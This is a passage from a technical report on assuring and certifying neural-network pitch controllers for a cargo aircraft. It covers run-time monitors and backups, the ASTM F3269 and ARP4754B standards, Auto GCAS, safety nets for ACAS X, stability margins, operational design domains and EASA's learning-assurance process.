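Engineers can work out the recoverable set before flight and store it as a formula, like the one above. This is very difficult with many variables, and the sets they can find are often much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the aircraft can simulate the backup in flight, starting from the predicted state, and check that it stays within every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as steady level flight. This works better for complicated aircraft, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends real-time reachability, which analyses the aircraft's future behaviour within the computing time available on board. Engineers use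 formal verification to prove that a set is recoverable.

The backup only has to keep the aircraft safe, not do the network's job. On the cargo aircraft, it could ignore the outer loop's request, lower the nose and hold a safe speed. Designers usually verify the backup thoroughly in advance, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that verification. The aircraft always holds one recovery plan that has passed the check and adopts a new plan only if that passes too. In their case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. This method depends on the checker and its model of the aircraft being right.

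The last decision is when to give control back to the network. If the network resumes as soon as the danger passes, it may fly the aircraft straight back to the boundary, and control can alternate every few cycles. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out actuators. A latched design waits for a separate release condition, such as five seconds of steady flight well inside the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that avoid abrupt switching by choosing the safe command closest to the network's command. Such a filter has to solve an optimisation problem every cycle, however, and on this aircraft the solver would be level A software.

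### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM turned this architecture into an industry practice for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and later revised it. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses "complex function" for anything not developed to accepted aviation practices, whether a neural network or a part bought off the shelf. Four assured components surround the complex function: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing independent measurements using known models of behaviour.

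The standard separates the bound that the aircraft must not cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the pitch example, the bound is 16 degrees and the last column of the table gives the threshold. The aircraft may cross the threshold in normal operation, but if it crosses the bound, the whole arrangement has failed.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain two rules that greatly affect cost. First, the assured components need the level that the complex function's job would require, so for the pitch controller they are all at level A. Second, every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it, and designers must fill any gap or forbid the network to operate there. For instance, lowering the nose does not work as a recovery just before touchdown. The maker would need another one, perhaps a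 climb at full power, or would have to stop the network from controlling the elevator below a certain height.

Nagarajan and colleagues also warn against seeing run-time assurance as a way to certify complex flight controllers. It assures that the aircraft stays safe whatever the controller does. In principle, it can be used even with a controller that keeps learning in flight. One of the standard's worked examples, contributed by an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot of this kind, with the pilot as a second backup. Another, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), is a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area. ASTM also wants developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This may be the biggest attraction for a company that expects to retrain its network every few months.

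### Auto GCAS

The best-known recovery function in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16s. It uses conventional algorithms, not learned ones, to predict the path a recovery would take, based on the aircraft's position and performance and stored terrain data. If that path would come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

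Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 rescue in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's combat aircraft, reports that testing up to 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

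This record is good evidence for the architecture because the primary controller is a human pilot, and nobody can trace a pilot's decisions to low-level requirements any more than a network's. The engineers only had to define when a collision was about to happen and which manoeuvre would prevent it.

The designers also carefully defined when the system should not intervene. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

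But Auto GCAS has an easier job than a backup for the pitch network would. It does not act if a supporting subsystem has failed, if the aircraft is too slow, or if its angle of attack is too high. In those cases the pilot keeps flying. If the monitor on the cargo aircraft rejects the network's commands, the backup has to fly the aircraft whatever its condition. Research aircraft such as the X-62A and NF-15B avoided much of this problem by carrying pilots who could take over from the learned controller.

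### What independence is worth

Suppose the pitch network issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one such command in a million. Unsafe commands would then go unhandled at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for a catastrophic condition. This calculation is appealing because engineers can test the rate assumed for the network. About 3,000 hours of representative flying or simulation without an unsafe command would support a rate of 10⁻³ per hour with 95% confidence, whereas supporting 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion hours.

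The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose that one unsafe command in 1,000 comes from a bad airspeed reading, perhaps because of ice in a probe, and that the monitor uses the same reading. The network pitches the nose up because the aircraft seems to be flying fast, and the monitor approves for the same reason. If λ is the rate of unsafe commands, p is the chance that the backup fails on demand and c is the share of unsafe commands whose cause also disables the monitor, the overall rate is

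λ × [c + (1 − c) × p]

| Share with a common cause (c) | Catastrophes per hour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One in 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

At one in 1,000, the rate is 10⁻⁶, which is 1,000 times the target, and even a perfect backup would not lower it. The maker would do better to give the monitor a separate source of airspeed, and could also have the input manager compare the reading with what the aircraft's attitude, thrust and acceleration imply. If that check caught 999 out of 1,000 bad readings, this cause would contribute only 10⁻⁹.

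Auto GCAS is a useful comparison for the assumed backup. By the usual statistical rule, 1,670 successes and no failures show with 95% confidence only that the system fails less than about once in 560 demands. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 98% as the share of ground collisions the system can prevent. That is excellent for a pilot aid, but as the only protection against a network that issues one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, it would allow one catastrophe every 50,000 hours.

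### Sharing assurance levels between independent parts

These probabilities make sense for probes icing over and processors failing, but not for mistakes in the monitor's software. Authorities address such mistakes through assurance levels, so a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ would not by itself satisfy them.

The development guidelines in ARP4754B do let independent parts of a design share the burden. If a catastrophe requires errors in two or more independent members of the design, the developer can choose between two allocations:

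| Allocation | Most demanding members | Any other member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One member carries the full level | One at level A | At least level C |
| Two members share it | Two at level B | At least level C |

A member may still need a higher level if an error in it alone could do serious harm. The developer also has to show two kinds of independence. The members must have different functional requirements, so that one mistaken requirement does not affect both, and they must be developed separately, so that one design or coding mistake does not affect both.

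The obvious allocation for the pitch controller is level A for the monitor, switch and backup together, and level C for the network. An imitation-trained network at level C is within EASA's initial limit on criticality, but it would exceed that limit if both parts were at level B. The monitor and backup would have to stay outside the AI/ML constituent, because no item inside the constituent may have a lower level than the constituent itself.

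Level C is still difficult because the network would need low-level requirements under DO-178C, as the runway sign classifier did. ASTM's standard appears less strict because it allows the complex function to have no assurance. The maker should establish early which of the two standards the authority will apply to a catastrophic failure condition.

### How the arrangement fails

Late switching is the most direct failure. If an overloaded processor adds another 0.1 seconds to the delay in the pitch example, an aircraft rotating at 20 degrees per second goes 2 degrees past the limit. Overestimating the backup's strength does more harm. With ice on the tail, the elevator might slow the rotation by only 15 degrees per second every second, so stopping would take 13.3 degrees instead of 10.

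Ice also shows why separate sensors are not enough. If engineers trained the network in a simulator and computed the recoverable set from the same aerodynamic data, an error in that data affects both. The network then commands too much elevator in the same conditions where the monitor overestimates what the backup can do.

A backup can also fail because of the state it starts from. Many control laws keep a running total of past errors to remove steady offsets. While the network is flying, the backup's total can grow meaninglessly large, and its first command may then be violent. The elevator may also be at its limit and moving the wrong way when the backup takes over. Testers therefore need to start the backup from the worst states the monitor permits, as well as from ordinary flight.

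Switching early avoids some of these problems but causes more false alarms, each of which is also a demand on the backup. Suppose the monitor wrongly rejects one command in 10 million. At 180,000 commands an hour, that is a false alarm about every 56 hours, compared with one genuine unsafe command every 1,000 hours. The backup therefore has to take control 19 times as often. If its failures are as dangerous after a false alarm as after an unsafe command, the rate of catastrophes rises from 10⁻⁹ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with the same network.

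An overcautious monitor can also make the network pointless. In the pitch example, the network may rotate the nose at 20 degrees per second only when the angle of attack is below 4 degrees. If a conventional controller could do everything the monitor allows, the maker has paid for two controllers and gained nothing. This objection is serious for inner loops, because a network trained to fly with a damaged tail would be most valuable where a conventional backup could not fly at all, and the coverage rule forbids the network to operate there. The case for a network is stronger if it saves fuel or gives a smoother ride in ordinary flight, since the backup can be worse at both and still be safe.

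### Safety nets

Another approach is to correct the network's mistakes before the aircraft flies. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tried this for collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. ACAS X, the newest family of airborne collision avoidance systems, looks up its advice in tables too large for current avionics. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB, while a typical flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables, but a network that is wrong about 1% of the time could send an aircraft towards the traffic it should avoid.

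The team, mostly at DLR, trained small networks on simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They then ran each network at every point in its table and, wherever it was wrong, stored the correct answer in a safety net. In use, the system first looks for the current situation in the safety net and runs the network only if it finds no match.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
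| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored, roughly | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined systems match the original tables at every point checked and return an answer in under a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's learning assurance objectives by construction. For example, EASA asks for a bound on how much worse a model may perform on inputs outside its training data, and here there are no such inputs.

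That guarantee holds only at the grid points. Between them, the system rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. Damour and colleagues proved agreement over continuous regions for an earlier safety net, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single moment of the encounter. The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real ones. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states in each part, compared with 53,792 in their simplified version.

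The method would not transfer easily to the pitch controller. A grid with 40 values for each of the six inputs has about 4.1 billion points. If the network were wrong at 2% of them and each exception took 28 bytes, the exceptions alone would fill about 2.3 GB. Because the elevator command is continuous, someone would also have to decide how large a difference counts as wrong. Rounding could make the command jump as the aircraft moved from one grid point to the next. Most importantly, the method needs a correct answer at every point, which exists for a network that imitates an existing control law but not for one trained by reward.

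### Guarding the network or assuring it

Safety nets depend on detailed evidence about the network itself. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that critical systems should depend on such evidence as little as possible. They say that testing alone cannot show that a component meets the required failure rates, so very high confidence needs a thorough understanding of how the component works, which nobody has for a trained network. They would instead trust simpler, conventionally engineered guards.

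Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is partly statistical. With no other information, n hours of testing without a failure give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. If engineers are already 95% confident, from examining the design, that a component has no faults, the same test supports a prediction of about 10n hours without a failure. Engineers can reach that confidence for a short, conventionally written monitor but, in Bloomfield and Rushby's view, not for a network.

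A guard may not always be possible. A self-driving car's guard has to know where the pedestrians are, and if it relies on the same learned perception system as the main controller, it will miss the same pedestrians the controller misses. Adding a second learned system helps less than it seems to, because some situations are hard for both and nobody can feasibly demonstrate that their failures are independent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly describes ordinary redundancy as vulnerable to the correlated faults common in learned components. Flight control is an easier case because the physics is well understood and conventional sensors measure the airspeed, angle of attack and pitch rate that a pitch monitor needs.

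There is also a good case for assuring the learned part. A guard can enforce only stated limits, and only if they leave enough margin to recover. A network that tracked the requested pitch badly but never approached a stall would not trigger the monitor, even if it repeatedly made the aircraft miss its approach path. A guard also cannot help where no simple backup exists. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit and describe a spectrum between them. Hobbs and colleagues strongly favour run-time assurance but say that some confidence in the primary controller is still needed.

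For the pitch controller, Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument about the catastrophic failure condition, since the monitor and backup can reach level A by known methods and the network cannot. But the rate of catastrophes still depends on how often the network issues unsafe commands, and estimating that requires evidence about the network. This also limits the promise of easy upgrades. A retrained network that issued unsafe commands ten times as often would raise the rate of catastrophes from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, even with the same monitor.

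## Writing requirements for behaviour that is not specified line by line

Counting a network's unsafe commands requires a written definition of what makes a command unsafe. The maker of the cargo aircraft can specify how the aircraft must fly when the network controls it, even though it can't specify the 4,673 parameters one by one. Most of these requirements would be familiar to an engineer who has worked only on conventional autopilots.

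### What the maker can still specify

The simplest requirements concern tracking. Engineers can limit how far the pitch angle stays from the angle the outer loop commands, how long the nose takes to settle and how far it overshoots. They can check these limits from flight or simulator recordings without looking inside the controller.

Limits on how fast the elevator moves are slightly harder. If the actuator can move the elevator at up to 60 degrees per second, successive commands should differ by at most 1.2 degrees. The network can't enforce that limit, because it has no memory and its six inputs don't include its own last command. The maker can put a rate limiter in the conventional code after the network, but should also require that the network rarely triggers it, because an active limiter delays the elevator and can make the aircraft oscillate.

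The maker also has to decide what happens after a sensor fails. A network computes an output from whatever numbers it receives, so if ice blocks a probe and the airspeed reading falls to 40 knots, it will issue an elevator command that is suited to 40 knots or is arbitrary. Conventional code has to reject the reading, and a requirement has to state what the system does next. Rushby, in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, discusses Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after losing reliable airspeed readings. The standard advice to pilots in that situation is to maintain pitch and thrust. Rushby thinks automation could do this or better, but warns that such a mode must not activate inadvertently. The cargo aircraft's backup also needs a mode for lost airspeed readings, since it normally holds a safe speed and can't do so without knowing the speed.

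### Why stability margins need replacing

Engineers also want to know how wrong their model of the aircraft can be before the aircraft becomes unstable. The traditional measures are the gain margin, which is how much stronger the controller's response could become before instability, and the phase margin, which is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) notes that these measures are established enough to appear in FAA regulations.

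Both measures assume a linear system, in which doubling the input doubles the output, so the margins are the same for small and large movements. A neural network might respond five times as strongly per degree to a 5-degree pitch error as to a 1-degree error, so it has no single gain margin.

One remedy is to treat the network as linear close to a chosen flight condition. This suits a ReLU network, because its output is exactly linear for as long as the same hidden units stay above zero:

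```
elevator = (W3·D2·W2·D1·W1)·x + constant
```

D1 and D2 keep the active units and set the others to zero. For steady flight at 120 knots, engineers can then find how strongly the command depends on each of the six inputs and calculate margins in the usual way. The result holds only in that small region. A gust can push the aircraft through several regions in a second, and a loop that is stable within each region can still be unstable when it keeps switching between them.

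*Control of a Tail-Sitter VTOL UAV Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) uses a fitted linear model to calculate stability margins for a neural controller on a drone that takes off standing on its tail. In one direction, the gain could rise 197-fold before the model became unstable. Real motors would reach their limits long before that, so the figure probably reflects the linear model more than the drone.

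Engineers can also look for the margins by trial in a simulator. Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, did this for a simulated missile-like airframe, on which a network set the gains of a conventional autopilot:

1. They multiplied the command to the actuator by k and raised k until the loop became unstable. The gain margin is 20 log₁₀(k) decibels.
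2. They instead delayed the command by Δt seconds and raised Δt until the loop became unstable. If f is the loop's crossover frequency, which they read from the resulting oscillation, the phase margin is 360 × f × Δt degrees.

The autopilot met the usual criteria of a 6-decibel gain margin (a factor of two) and a 45-degree phase margin at the three altitudes reported. If the pitch controller's crossover frequency were 1 Hz, a 45-degree margin would let it tolerate 0.125 seconds of extra delay, or about six commands. This method works on any controller, but each result covers only the simulated flights, so a network could pass with 1-degree requests and fail with 5-degree ones.

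Even with a linear controller, a loop with large gain and phase margins can also become unstable if gain and phase both change slightly at the same time. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore use the disk margin, which allows gain and phase to vary together. A symmetric disk of size α covers any gain factor between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α). They use α = 0.353, which allows the gain to vary from 0.70 to 1.43 times its normal value and guarantees a phase margin of at least 20 degrees.

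Their method alternates ordinary reinforcement learning with a correction that moves the parameters to nearby values for which they can prove the margin. On a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, networks without the guarantee scored about 3,000 points out of a possible 4,000, the guaranteed network about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee about 1,500. This is a good result, but the guaranteed network had only 16 hidden units and no biases, and the proof used a simplified model with a rigid rod. The pitch controller has 128 hidden units, and the aircraft's behaviour changes with speed and altitude.

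The maker could instead require the aircraft to stay within a stated distance of the intended response, given disturbances up to a stated size. Zenati (2022), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, calculates the worst-case deviation of a neural control loop from an ideal reference model, using a robot arm and a lunar lander as examples. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned correction with a conventional feedback controller on a model of an F-18. Its analysis relates the feedback strength needed to the size of the disturbances and the network's permitted error. In *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee likewise comes from the conventional controller that the network augments. Augmenting a conventional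 controller seems to be the most practical approach for an inner loop, as long as that controller can stabilise the aircraft by itself.

### From a concept of operations to an ODD

All these requirements need a stated set of conditions in which they apply, and EASA asks for this at two levels. The operational domain (OD) describes the conditions in which the whole system is meant to work. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the learned component, in enough detail to select training data and to check incoming data in flight. Aviation engineers already record operating conditions, but EASA considers their current practice too informal for machine learning.

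Werner and colleagues at DLR propose a method for writing both documents to fill the gap they found in EASA's guidance. They apply the method to PYCASX, which uses neural networks to compress collision-avoidance tables, as the safety-net system does.

They begin with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for what tasks and in what situations, including some beyond its limits. PYCASX gives a pilot last-resort advice in one class of European airspace, where both aircraft broadcast their positions. From this description and existing standards, the team builds the OD as a table of 37 conditions and marks each as included or excluded. They then go through the table for each network separately and ask whether the condition affects it and in what form. For the network that gives vertical advice, some of the results are:

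| Operational domain | ODD of the vertical network | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each aircraft between 10,000 and 66,000 feet | Altitude difference up to 10,000 feet either way | Only the difference affects the advice |
| Any latitude and longitude | Left out | No effect on vertical advice |
| No terrain or structures | Left out | Other systems warn of these |
| Position from GPS | GPS error of zero | The sensor's accuracy affects the inputs |
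| Pilot or remote pilot | Pilot reaction time of zero | A delay would change the best advice |

The 10,000 feet is the vertical distance two aircraft close in the 60 seconds the network covers, if each approaches the other at 5,000 feet per minute. The full method also records where each input comes from and how its values are distributed. The team left most distributions blank because they depend on data not yet collected.

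Werner and colleagues list 16 conditions in the ODD for their horizontal network, whereas an earlier ODD for a similar system, from the EASA research project MLEAP, had only six ranges. The additions include how quickly the aircraft can turn and whether the other aircraft is an aeroplane. Without the aeroplane condition, the ODD would allow encounters with helicopters into the training data.

A longer list isn't necessarily realistic, though. The team took its assumption of zero reaction time from previous research. If a pilot takes five seconds to begin a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft ends up about 170 feet lower than it would with an immediate response. Stating the assumption at least lets a reviewer challenge it.

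The team acknowledges that the tabular format also can't represent conditions that depend on one another. The table includes every combination of the listed values, so an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with an airspeed of zero counts as within the OD.

### Requirements and a domain for the pitch controller

The cargo aircraft's concept of operations might be to carry freight between small airfields under a remote pilot's supervision, with a conventional controller handling take-off and landing. A short ODD for the network could then look like this:

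| Condition | Permitted | How the aircraft or operator checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airspeed | 100 to 200 knots | Air data probes |
| Altitude | Up to 15,000 feet | Pressure sensors |
| Angle of attack (α) | −2 to 16 degrees | Vanes |
| Pitch rate (q) | −20 to 20 degrees per second | Gyroscopes |
| Pitch angle, actual and requested | −15 to 20 degrees | Attitude sensors and outer-loop software |
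| Centre of gravity | 20% to 30% of the wing's chord | Loading check before flight |
| Vertical gusts | Up to 10 knots | Weather forecast only |
| Combinations | Load from −1 to 2.5 g, and α + 0.1q + q²/40 ≤ 16 when the nose is rising | Accelerometer and monitor |
| Excluded | Icing, flight below 200 feet, invalid airspeed | Ice detector, radar altimeter and input manager |

The network has no input for the centre of gravity, but a tail-heavy aircraft is less stable, so the training data and tests have to cover every permitted centre-of-gravity position. The angle of attack range extends to 16 degrees because the run-time monitor can leave the network in control up to that angle. With a lower limit, the network could be flying outside its domain without triggering the monitor.

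The load condition excludes many combinations that the separate ranges would allow. Suppose that level flight at 100 knots needs an angle of attack of 8 degrees, and that lift is proportional to the angle and to the square of the airspeed. An angle of 16 degrees at 200 knots would then produce 8 g and probably break the wing, even though both values are within their ranges. A limit of 2.5 g allows only 5 degrees at that speed. Overall, the limit excludes about a third of the combinations that the two ranges allow.

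Within this domain, the maker might write four requirements:

1. In still air, after a sudden change of up to 5 degrees in the requested pitch, the aircraft shall settle within 0.5 degrees of the request in four seconds and overshoot by no more than 0.5 degrees.
2. For the same requests, the loop shall remain stable if the elevator command is between half and twice its normal strength, or arrives up to 0.125 seconds late.
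3. Within 0.1 seconds of the input manager declaring the airspeed invalid, the backup shall take control and hold a preset pitch angle, with preset thrust.
4. The network shall never let the angle of attack exceed 16 degrees.

No controller can satisfy the fourth requirement, though it sounds like the most important. If an aircraft flying level at 100 knots meets an upward gust of 15 knots, its angle of attack jumps from 8 to about 16.5 degrees before the elevator moves. The requirement also doesn't specify the starting conditions, and no elevator command would help an aircraft that starts at 15.9 degrees with its nose rising quickly. The maker could therefore blame any failed test on the conditions, and the authority would have no agreed basis for disagreeing.

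A better version limits what the network does and leaves room for the gusts in the ODD:

> In still air, starting from steady flight anywhere in the ODD, the network shall keep the angle of attack at or below 10 degrees, whatever permitted pitch angle the outer loop requests.

A 10-knot gust at 100 knots adds 5.7 degrees, for a total of 15.7. Testers can check the new requirement, and the gust limit is now an explicit assumption that others can challenge. The monitor also needs a gust allowance. At higher speeds, the load becomes excessive well before the wing stalls, so the maker would need a similar requirement for load.

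The repair also exposes a conflict with the first requirement. If the outer loop suddenly asks for 5 degrees more pitch at 100 knots, a network that responds promptly could take the angle of attack towards 13 degrees. The maker has to state that the angle limit takes priority and that tracking may be slower near that limit. Otherwise, the training examples or the reward formula will determine which requirement takes priority, and the reviewers may never notice that there was a choice to make.

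### Whether data or a reward can be a requirement

Some engineers would regard the training data itself as a requirement. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) argues that a dataset may be part of a system's specification, or all of it where only input-output pairs can define the behaviour. This is easiest to accept for vision, since nobody can describe a runway in pixels. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) argues more broadly that people give autonomous systems objectives they can define only partly or implicitly, and so leave the systems to decide the details. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA also accepted that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and that this behaviour can't be separated from the system's data and learning process.

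Rushby sees the lack of explicit requirements, with "just training data" in their place, as part of the problem. If a dataset is the whole specification, a wrong example counts as correct, and so does any behaviour between the examples, because there is no independent standard to judge the network against. The objection is weaker for a network that imitates an existing control law, because the network can be judged against that law.

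A reward formula applies to every state the simulator can reach, and it can express preferences that are awkward to write as limits, such as a smoother ride. But it ranks networks by their average score, whereas a safety requirement limits what may happen on each flight. Suppose the formula deducts 1,000 points for a stall. A network that stalls once in 100,000 flights then loses an average of 0.01 points per flight. If its better tracking earns it 0.02 points more per flight than a network that never stalls, it still gets the higher score.

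A reward can leave out an important requirement, as Shin and colleagues found when they trained an autopilot. When they rewarded it for staying close to the requested acceleration and moving the fin gently, it learned a response with a large initial movement in the wrong direction. They got a better response by first writing requirements based on conventional criteria such as rise time, damping and overshoot, then using them to shape a reference curve and rewarding the autopilot for following it.

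Two proposals fall between these positions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes requirements for the dataset, such as covering the input range and containing more examples where mistakes are more dangerous. Engineers could then check the data against those requirements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* keeps written requirements above the network and treats the trained model as the low-level requirements, as with the runway sign classifier. It makes the case for this approach only at level D.

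The maker of the pitch controller can write down the behaviour that matters for safety, so it has little reason to rely on data or a reward as the only requirement. It should treat both as design material, with requirements of their own, and judge the finished network against the list above. Werner and colleagues found EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may derive an ODD from data they have already collected or must derive it from the system's requirements. They started from the requirements, which seems safer because an ODD derived from a dataset will match that dataset even if the dataset has gaps.

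### How a missing requirement shows up

Structural coverage can expose a missing requirement in hand-written software, but it helps little with a neural network because one test can exercise all the code. A missing requirement therefore tends to show up as behaviour that nobody can explain.

Suppose the remote pilot abandons an approach at 400 feet, and the outer loop's pitch request jumps from −3 to 12 degrees. Both angles are within the ODD, so they pass every range check. But the first requirement covers only changes of up to 5 degrees, and so does the training data. In a simulator, the nose drops for half a second before it rises. The testers can't record a failure, because no requirement covers a 15-degree change, but they can't call the behaviour acceptable either. The cause is that the ODD has no row for the difference between the actual and requested pitch.

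The maker could have the outer loop raise its request gradually, or extend the requirement to 15 degrees and retrain the network. Either change takes little work at this stage. Finding such cases is harder, because the DLR method assumes that anything absent from the OD does not affect the system. Werner and colleagues say that developers must validate those assumptions. For the pitch controller, that means deliberately varying conditions that nobody listed, such as flap position, fuel sloshing in a half-empty tank or a worn actuator. If one of them changes how the aircraft flies, it belongs in the ODD, either as a range or as an exclusion.

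## Controlling the data, the simulator and the reward

Once the maker of the cargo aircraft has written the requirements and the ODD, it can start training the network. Nobody can review the network's 4,673 parameters, so the authority has to examine what went into training. EASA has a fairly complete procedure for doing this with supervised learning. Reinforcement learning is harder to control, because a simulator and a reward formula take the place of the data.

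### The W-shaped process

EASA developed its procedure with Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the visual landing aid. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, came out in March 2020, and EASA calls it a first major step in defining learning assurance. A second report in 2021 covered topics the first had left out.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to the code and verification leading back up. The 2020 report adds a second V, so that one covers learning and the other implementation. A presentation by EASA names nine steps. For a pitch network that imitates an existing control law, they might go like this:

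1. The maker derives data requirements from the ODD, such as 10,000 examples below 110 knots with the centre of gravity at its rear limit.
2. It collects the data and divides it into training, validation and test sets.
3. It plans the learning process, including the network's size, the training algorithm and the accuracy to reach.
4. It trains candidate networks on the training set and compares them on the validation set.
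5. It verifies the chosen network on the test set, which nobody has used until now.
6. It implements the network on the aircraft's computer.
7. It verifies the implemented network, partly by running the test set again.
8. It goes back to the data and confirms that all three sets met their requirements.
9. It confirms that the finished component meets the requirements it started from.

Running the test set before and after implementation helps locate faults. If the average error is 0.1 degrees of elevator on the training computer and 0.4 degrees on the aircraft's computer, something went wrong in the conversion.

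The three sets have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong with flight recordings. If the maker assigns individual readings at random, 80% of them to training, about 96% of the test readings will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. Readings come 50 times a second, so neighbouring ones are almost identical, and a network that had merely memorised its examples would pass. Assigning whole flights to one set or another avoids this, but it doesn't help with an error that all the flights share. If every recording comes from an aircraft with a misaligned angle-of-attack vane, wrong commands will count as correct in the test set.

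### Why generalisation bounds are too loose

Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on "unseen operational data" after training on samples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that offers such a guarantee by limiting how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training examples.

The simplest bound counts the networks that training could have produced. Say that a network fails on an input if its command is more than half a degree from the correct one. With N independent examples and H possible networks, the following holds for all of them at once, with 95% confidence:

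true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √((ln H + 3) / 2N)

H appears because a bad network can do well on the examples by luck, and the more networks training can choose from, the more likely at least one will.

If each of the pitch network's parameters is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁴⁹⁵³⁶ possible networks, and ln H is about 103,650. Suppose the trained network makes no mistakes on a million examples. Under the bound, it could still fail on up to 23% of new inputs. A sharper formula for the case of no observed mistakes lowers that limit to 10%. To reduce the 23% to one in 1,000 using the original bound, the maker would need about 52 billion examples, which is 33 years of continuous flying.

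Researchers have found tighter bounds that account for how training searches among the networks, but for most neural networks these are still far too loose for flight control. A test set that the maker opens only after fixing the network is more useful. H is then 1, and a million independent test examples without a failure lower the simple bound to about 0.12%.

Even that result assumes that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. This is doubtful for a controller, because its own commands affect the inputs it receives next. The bound also applies only to an average, so all the failures could lie close to the stall. EASA has sponsored research on practical ways to assess generalisation through its MLEAP project. An applicant would probably have to combine several kinds of evidence.

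### When a simulator replaces the data set

In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own examples by flying the simulator, and the states it visits change as it improves, so there is no finished data set to divide into three. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the University of York's safety-case method, AMLAS, to this situation. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, keeps the original six stages, from scoping the safety case to deployment, and changes the data stage most.

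In place of data sets, the developers write a training plan and an internal test plan. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers don't get to see. Imrie and colleagues also carry over four properties that AMLAS requires of data. For the pitch controller, they might mean the following:

| Property | In a data set | In a simulator and training plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The recorded commands are correct | The simulated aircraft moves like the real one |
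| Completeness | The recordings cover the ODD | The simulator can reproduce everything in the ODD |
| Relevance | The recordings come from the same sensors | Simulated readings have realistic noise and delay |
| Balance | No important condition is too rare | Enough training flights start close to the limits |

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes how accurate the simulator has to be as an unsettled question. Training can take millions of simulated runs, so a very detailed model may be too slow. One compromise is to train the network on a textbook model first, then refine it on a more accurate one.

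To be accredited, a simulator usually needs only to be accurate enough for a declared use. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) applies this principle to learned simulators, and asks whether they respond correctly to the actions that the controller under test chooses. That question is worth asking about conventional simulators too. The maker might find that its simulator closely matches 500 hours of recordings from the old control law. But if the old law never moved the elevator abruptly, the match is little evidence that the simulator is accurate for a network that does.

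The maker could write a separate assurance case for the simulator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator for training and evaluating AI air traffic controllers, and this simulator has its own assurance case. The paper treats the simulator's accuracy as something to establish before anyone uses it to assure an AI agent.

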